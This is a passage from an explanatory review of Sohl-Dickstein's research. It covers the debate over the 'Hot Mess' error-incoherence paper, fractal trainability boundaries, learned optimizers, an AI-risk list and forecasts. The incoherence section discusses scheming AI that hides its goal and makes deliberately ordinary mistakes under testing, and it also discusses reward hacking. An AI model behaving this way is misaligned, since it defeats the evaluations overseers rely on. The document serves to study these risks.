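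Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions. LessWrong user RobertM's post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, published on 4 February 2026, emphasized the decreases in error-incoherence. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. RobertM thought the upward trends for Qwen3 looked like noise.

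Sohl-Dickstein replied that intelligence and error-incoherence had a robust positive relationship in two of the paper's three settings. But one of those is his 2023 survey of people's impressions, and the other is an experiment on very small models. Results were mixed in the third setting, the only one with real language models. His more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed task, fits the data better than the original theory does.

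In the small-model experiment, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the best value of something. A conventional optimizer searched for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables, which curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. It started from 20,000 random points and took 4,096 small downhill steps from each. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, then learned to predict the optimizer's next step. They had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

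When the trained networks had to produce the path themselves, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM objected that the small networks never had a wrong objective and were biased because they could not follow the path, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about a capable AI that has a different objective.

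The experiment's measure of variance is also a problem. The networks always chose the most probable next token, so a network starting from the same point would take the same path every time. The variance presumably comes from the 4,096 different starting points. If so, a network that always stopped halfway to the target would be making a systematic error, but that error would count as variance, because the finishing points would lie on all sides of the target and average out to almost no bias.

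### Why variance might grow, and when bias might win

Hägele and colleagues didn't investigate the cause of their results, but they suggest two reasons to expect inconsistent errors. One is that optimizers have measure zero among all dynamical systems. RobertM replied in a critique that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that developers usually have to work hard to give a system any interesting property. But that applies equally to making an AI a reliable optimizer and to giving it the right goal, so it doesn't show which will be harder, or therefore which kind of failure will be more common.

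The other suggestion is that small random errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. But bias accumulates too. Suppose each step pushes an agent off course by a fixed amount b, plus random noise with variance s. After n steps, the variance is ns and the squared bias is n²b², so bias eventually dominates in this simple model. The experiments found the reverse, which suggests that the language models had little constant drift on these tasks or that their variance grew faster than ns.

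The tasks also had clear and correct targets, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. The paper warns that results could be very different when developers train a model towards the wrong target. It divides bias into two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. The first gap and the variance should shrink as models become more capable, but there is no reason to expect the second gap to shrink, so it could come to make up most of the error.

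Sohl-Dickstein had written in 2022 about this danger of optimizing a proxy too well. Because of it, the paper's reassurance applies only to goals that nobody trained for. For the same reason, the paper concludes that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals has become relatively more important. Developers train models on imperfect proxies all the time, so this exception could cover a large share of real systems.

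### Inferring goals from errors

Even where the measurements are sound, their implications for a much more powerful AI are unclear. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, extremely incoherent by the paper's definition, and asked why anyone should find that reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any goal the model pursued against its training would be inconsistent between copies of the model and over time.

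The measure doesn't support such a general conclusion. A model could do its job correctly except that it takes the same harmful action once in every 2,000 runs. Its variance would be about 0.001 and its bias² 0.0000005, so its error-incoherence would be almost 1. Over a million runs, it would take that action about 500 times. Sohl-Dickstein is right that most copies would not be pursuing the harmful goal at any given moment, which would make a coordinated plan difficult, but a single copy could do some kinds of harm on its own.

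David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, gave a better reason to care about variance. Many people who worry about misalignment expect an AI's capabilities to carry over to new situations more reliably than its good intentions do. Such an AI would be very good at pursuing its goal, but the goal might be wrong. Johnston argued that it should fail consistently, because it would work out the best way to reach its goal and normally take it. An AI that picked a new goal at random each day would keep undoing its own work, which is hard to reconcile with great competence. High variance is therefore some evidence against this scenario.

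Johnston cited an agent trained to collect a coin in a platform game, which had instead learned to run to the right. It failed competently and in the same way each time, as in the worrying scenario. He also regarded the small-model experiment as evidence that models learn the right target first, though he was unsure how strong that evidence was. Overall, he thought it fair to call the paper "extremely weak evidence" for expecting confusion rather than scheming from far more powerful systems.

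Johnston makes an exception for situations where randomizing is as good as any fixed choice. Another commenter thought this exception was important, because the best strategy in many games is to be unpredictable. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each move a third of the time, and would look incoherent to anyone who scored the moves. The objection is weaker if one scores results instead of moves, since a poker player who varies every bet can still win money consistently. It doesn't apply to the paper's exam questions, which each have one correct answer. It matters more for conclusions about AI systems that compete with people, where erratic moves could be part of a coherent plan.

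A schemer, meaning an AI that hides its real goal until it can act on it, is harder to fit into this framework. RobertM accused the paper of ruling out such systems by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, saying that a schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM replied to Johnston that schemers could look "incoherent" but friendly while researchers were measuring them. Both can be right, because a schemer's behaviour would be biased if one could observe all of it, including the moment when it stops cooperating, but tests cover only the situations that researchers create. A capable schemer would have good reason to make ordinary, inconsistent mistakes in those situations.

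The two sides also disagree about how far to extrapolate. Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends more than thought experiments, because the scaling laws that relate a model's size to its overall error have often held from toy systems up to intelligent models. This is a reasonable general policy, but it requires a stable trend. The paper's trend for reasoning length is fairly stable, but the direction of its trend for model size, which is closer to the question of superintelligence, depends on the task.

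### The revision

RobertM's broadest complaint was about the word "incoherence". The paper originally used it to mean the share of error due to variance, but readers naturally took it to mean confused or self-defeating behaviour. The accompanying blog post made this worse by switching between the two meanings.

One of the researchers conceded much of this in the comments, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had studied. The researcher said they had not studied two other meanings of coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and took the blame for its sloppiness.

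RobertM also corrected the critique, which had originally said that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. After Johnston objected, RobertM changed this to say that coherence stayed the same or increased in most experiments.

The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and both the paper and the blog post now apply the idea to a model's errors more often than to the model itself.

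| Where | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's abstract, on longer reasoning | "the more incoherent they become" | "the more incoherent their failures become" |
| Blog post, on model size | "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
| Blog post, on future accidents | "Our results are evidence" | "Our results are a piece of evidence" |
| Blog post, on research priorities | "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |

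Hägele and colleagues also added a paragraph to the blog post to explain that their method can't confidently measure hidden or open-ended goals. They now describe the link with longer tasks as their most robust finding.

The changes to the paper are less thorough. Its main text still says in places that models themselves become more incoherent. The abstract's forecast also matches the version on the ICLR website: AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal".

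## Fractals in training, the list of AI risks and the advice to scientists

Hägele and colleagues studied how a trained model's answers vary between attempts. Sohl-Dickstein's February 2024 post is about unpredictability during training, when a tiny change in the settings can determine whether a network trains successfully.

### Fractal boundaries

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent. They calculate how a slight change in each parameter would affect the network's error, or loss. Then they move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Each step applies the same function to the result of the previous step. The learning rate controls the size of the steps. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose rather than one that training adjusts.

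In the simplest case, the network has one parameter w and the loss is w²/2, which has a curvature of 1. The slope at w is w, so a step with learning rate r turns w into (1 − r)w. At a rate of 1.9, each step multiplies w by −0.9, and a run that starts at w = 1 is within 0.01 of the minimum after 50 steps. At a rate of 2.1, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and the same run is more than 100 away from the minimum after 50 steps. The boundary between success and failure is a single point, r = 2.

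The best rate in this example is 1, which reaches the minimum in one step. With more parameters, the best rate is usually much closer to the boundary. If the loss has a curvature of 50 in one direction and 1 in another, training diverges at rates above 2/50, or 0.04, and the best rate is 2/51, or about 0.039.

Sohl-Dickstein mapped the boundary for a network with two layers of parameters, 16 inputs and 16 hidden units. He gave each layer its own learning rate and trained the network on random data, starting every run from the same parameters. Each pixel in his pictures is one training run. Its position gives the two learning rates, and its colour shows whether the run converged or diverged. He zoomed in on the boundary and found intricate structure at every scale, until the computer's 16 digits of precision ran out.

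In the companion paper, *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), he reports fractals under all six conditions he tried. Besides the original set-up, he used two other activation functions (the functions that hidden units apply to their inputs), a single training example, and small random batches of data. In the last variation, he replaced one of the learning rates with the average starting value of the parameters. The fractals with random batches surprised him because he had expected the noise to blur the fine detail.

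Sohl-Dickstein measured each boundary's fractal dimension by covering the boundary with boxes and counting them. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the number needed for a smooth line, which has dimension 1, and quadruples it for a filled area, which has dimension 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) reports that the dimensions he measured ranged from 1.17 to 1.98.

Only part of the boundary is fractal. If the first layer's learning rate is very small, only the second layer trains, and the problem is about as simple as the one-parameter example. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to magnify, so his pictures don't show how much of the boundary is fractal.

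Later theoretical work found the same behaviour in much simpler systems. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added a cosine ripple to a one-parameter quadratic loss. The boundary became fractal at about the point where the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex, so that it no longer curved upwards everywhere. But non-convexity isn't always enough. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, studied a network that only has to make the product of two numbers equal a target. Its loss is non-convex, yet they proved that almost every starting point has a single critical learning rate. When they added a penalty for large parameters, the boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge became fractal.

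Torkamandi repeated the experiment on a small transformer with 95,973 parameters, trained on Shakespeare, and measured fractal dimensions from about 1.54 to 1.98. Torkamandi also used a stricter test of convergence, because Sohl-Dickstein had counted a run as converged if its final loss was lower than its initial loss. The values near 2 call for some caution because random speckle would also have a dimension of about 2.

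At a more realistic scale, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, trained language models with 50 million parameters and gave different parts of the model different learning rates. Random search often failed because the boundary between stable and unstable training had a complex shape, which they compare to Sohl-Dickstein's. But the landscape within the stable region was fairly well behaved, so a search that stayed close to earlier good settings worked. The settings it found also sped up the training of much larger models. A fractal boundary therefore doesn't prevent developers from finding good hyperparameters.

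Sohl-Dickstein himself was interested in learned optimizers, small neural networks that replace hand-written rules for updating parameters. Researchers train a learned optimizer by having it train other networks and then adjusting it to improve the results. Near a fractal boundary, a tiny adjustment can turn success into failure, so the local slope is a poor guide to what to change. Staying away from the boundary isn't a good solution, because the best settings are usually close to it.

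Sohl-Dickstein helped build VeLO, a learned optimizer that took 4,000 TPU-months to train (a TPU is a Google AI chip). In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report that VeLO still failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. Their own optimizer took 4.5 GPU-hours to train and works on a model with 1.3 billion. Among other changes, they let the user set the step size, so the optimizer no longer has to learn it. Sohl-Dickstein had varied this same setting in most of his fractal pictures.

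Fractals are probably only part of the difficulty with learned optimizers. According to *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), they often can't compete with hand-designed optimizers because they are trained mostly on short runs. The paper's method beat two well-tuned hand-designed optimizers, though the language models had at most 124 million parameters. In 2024, Sohl-Dickstein predicted that such techniques would transform AI "over the next several years", but progress on learned optimizers has so far been more modest.

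### A list of AI risks

The post of September 2023, *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, is a long outline of ways AI could go wrong. Sohl-Dickstein expects AI to do far more good than harm, and says that none of the ideas are new. He suggests four criteria for choosing which risks to work on:

- **Probability:** how likely the events that lead to the harm are.
- **Severity:** how bad the harm would be, which depends partly on a person's values.
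- **Cascading consequences:** how far the harm would weaken society's ability to deal with later risks.
- **Comparative advantage:** what skills or resources a person has that others lack.

He leaves aside existing harms, such as biased results, because researchers already work on them. His main future risks are these:

| Risk | How the harm would happen | One of his suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | AI does most existing jobs, causing mass unemployment and unrest | Universal basic income |
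| Manipulation | AI generates text, sound and video to persuade or addict one particular person | Filters that keep the information but remove the manipulation |
| Weapons | Attackers use autonomous weapons that nobody can trace to them, and small groups gain access to biological weapons | Safeguards throughout a model's training |
| Surveillance | AI monitors all communications and predicts each person's actions, so opposition movements cannot organize unseen | US jobs for AI researchers from oppressive regimes |
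| Concentration of power | A small group controls the best AI, and its quirks and interests affect everyone | Cheaper or open-source AI |
| Gradual loss of control | People hand over one decision after another until they can no longer change course | Laws that keep humans involved in decisions |

He also lists the breakdown of institutions that depend on people pursuing proxies inefficiently. He expects many of these harms to arrive at once, which would make each of them harder to handle. Some of the remedies conflict. Open-source models, for example, would spread power more widely but also put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Sohl-Dickstein says he doesn't know whether releasing them is a good idea in general.

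His list also includes superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal, which he considers improbable but potentially severe. One reason he thinks it improbable is the hot mess theory. Another, from the March 2023 post, is that the scenario depends on a chain of untested assumptions. If four independent assumptions each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 percent. That is a good reason to doubt any detailed forecast, but a 24 percent chance of catastrophe would still be alarming.

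He suspects that this risk is popular with technical people because it is the only one that seems solvable by thinking hard and doing good research. The other risks are at least as much social and political as technical. Even if he is right about why the risk is popular, that has no bearing on how likely it is. By his fourth criterion, the fact that it seems solvable through research is even a reason for machine-learning researchers to work on it.

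Sohl-Dickstein thinks people who care most about human extinction should also work on less extreme risks, because society must solve those first. Preventing an existential disaster would take careful cooperation, which would be much harder amid war, widespread addiction or unreliable supplies of food and electricity. This argument is persuasive if the lesser harms come first. If AI advances very quickly, the greater harms may follow soon after, and people would have to work on both at once.

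Finally, he wants researchers to test claims about risk through experiments or formal proofs, since purely verbal arguments can be wrong without anyone noticing. Most of the risks on his own list are supported only by verbal arguments. Manipulation is a partial exception, for which he cites a study he worked on. In that study, almost imperceptible changes to images misled image-recognition models and also biased what people perceived. He proposes measuring how the ability to influence someone grows with model size and the amount of data about that person.

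### Advice to scientists

By August 2025, Sohl-Dickstein was urging scientists to plan their careers around the possibility that AI would soon do their work better than they could. His talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2025) takes its title from a book by the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch defined by human impact on the Earth. Sohl-Dickstein suggests it could be short if humans soon stop being the main intellects driving change. He gave the talk again in April 2026, at an ICLR workshop on science after artificial general intelligence (AGI).

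He asked the audience to imagine that AI will be able to do anything they can do at a computer or in a paper notebook. When someone asked what AGI meant, he compared it to early aircraft. In 1901 a machine glided 100 metres, and by 1905 one could fly under control for 38 minutes. People could have argued about which of these machines really flew, but it soon stopped mattering.

He first advises scientists to choose projects that will still matter when they are finished. Otherwise, a scientist might work hard for two years on something that a new model could then do in three days. He therefore recommends fast, targeted work in fairly large collaborations. He finds it "horrifying" that this advice discourages open-ended exploration, but thinks the advice is probably right.

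He also tells scientists to use AI tools even when they are awkward, and to make their plans match their beliefs. He met a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years but still planned to finish a PhD, take a postdoc and look for a faculty job. He argues that because no career is safe from disruption, people should pursue the option with the greatest upside.

That last step needs more support. Suppose a cautious career has a 90 percent chance of success, an ambitious one has a 30 percent chance, and AI has a 50 percent chance of ruining either. The chances of success fall to 45 and 15 percent, but the cautious career is still three times as likely to succeed. His advice makes more sense if the cautious career takes longer to succeed, because AI then has more time to disrupt it.

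For choosing research projects, he uses a set of questions:

- **Impact:** How much good would the project do if it worked perfectly, and would it still matter by the time it was finished?
- **Scale:** Would more computing power and better AI make the work more valuable, or make it unnecessary?
- **Opportunity cost:** How much time and effort would it take, how soon would there be signs of success, and what could be reused if it failed?
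- **Comparative advantage:** Why is this person right for the project? A clever new idea is rarely a good answer, because success usually depends on execution.
- **Redundancy:** How many other people are already doing the same thing?

Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers neglect the last question most. If everyone immediately agrees that a project is a good idea, ten other groups are probably working on it. He recommends "weirder" projects, which sound odd at first but whose value the researcher can explain clearly. In his slides, he suggests several areas, including AI for science, safety research, the behaviour of groups of AI agents, and government policy, where few people have technical knowledge.

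Several people in the 2025 audience questioned the premise. One said that models still have gaps in their logic, whereas a PhD student builds new knowledge on a solid foundation. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the practical test is whether models can do useful and novel tasks, and said that two had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That was good evidence that models can solve hard, self-contained problems, but it didn't really address whether small errors accumulate over years of research.

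Another person warned that apparently exponential growth may be the start of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that it must flatten eventually, and said the question was whether that would happen before or after AI reached human level. He thought physical resources were very far from being a constraint. Other limits, such as a shortage of good training data, are still possible.

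A third questioner doubted that progress in software would carry over to the physical world, and mentioned that self-driving cars avoided highways. Sohl-Dickstein said highway driving was easier than street driving and that Google was being extraordinarily cautious. He added that the cars were already significantly safer than human drivers, but he didn't say whether AI would make similar progress in other physical work.

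He was less sure what people would do once AI could do their jobs. He suggested taxing the text that AI models generate and distributing the money, but had no good answer to what he himself would do or what he should teach his children.

### His forecasts

In September 2023, Sohl-Dickstein guessed that broadly human-level AI was between 4 and 40 years away, or between 2027 and 2063. In the 2025 talk, he told scientists to plan for AI that, in "2 to 5-ish years" (between 2027 and 2030), could do their intellectual work. The earliest date hardly changed, but the latest is more than three decades earlier. The forecasts aren't quite equivalent, since the first may include physical work.

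The shorter range also matches the consensus in San Francisco's AI labs, according to his slides. He takes that consensus seriously because the people building the technology see no obvious obstacles. But people who expect AI to stall are less likely to join those labs, so the consensus is weaker evidence than it seems.

The talk also included two predictions that are easier to check. One was that models were "quite likely" to solve open problems in theoretical mathematics within about six months. Models had solved such problems by late 2026, so he was right that they would, but this alone doesn't show whether he was right about the timing.

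His other prediction used data from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Sohl-Dickstein extrapolated that models would manage a full day's work by early 2027, or perhaps 2028 at a higher success rate.

The first part came true about a year early. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 and a half hours. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the older pace of doubling every seven months. At an 80 percent success rate, the model's horizon was just over an hour. That horizon would reach eight hours in late 2027 at the older pace, or around the start of 2027 at the faster one.

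The longest estimates are less certain because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), even the enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

Sohl-Dickstein also said the prediction was about "intellectual labor", which is broader than what METR measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the times are for people new to a project. METR expects horizons for other kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a day's programming may still fail at much shorter tasks in other fields.
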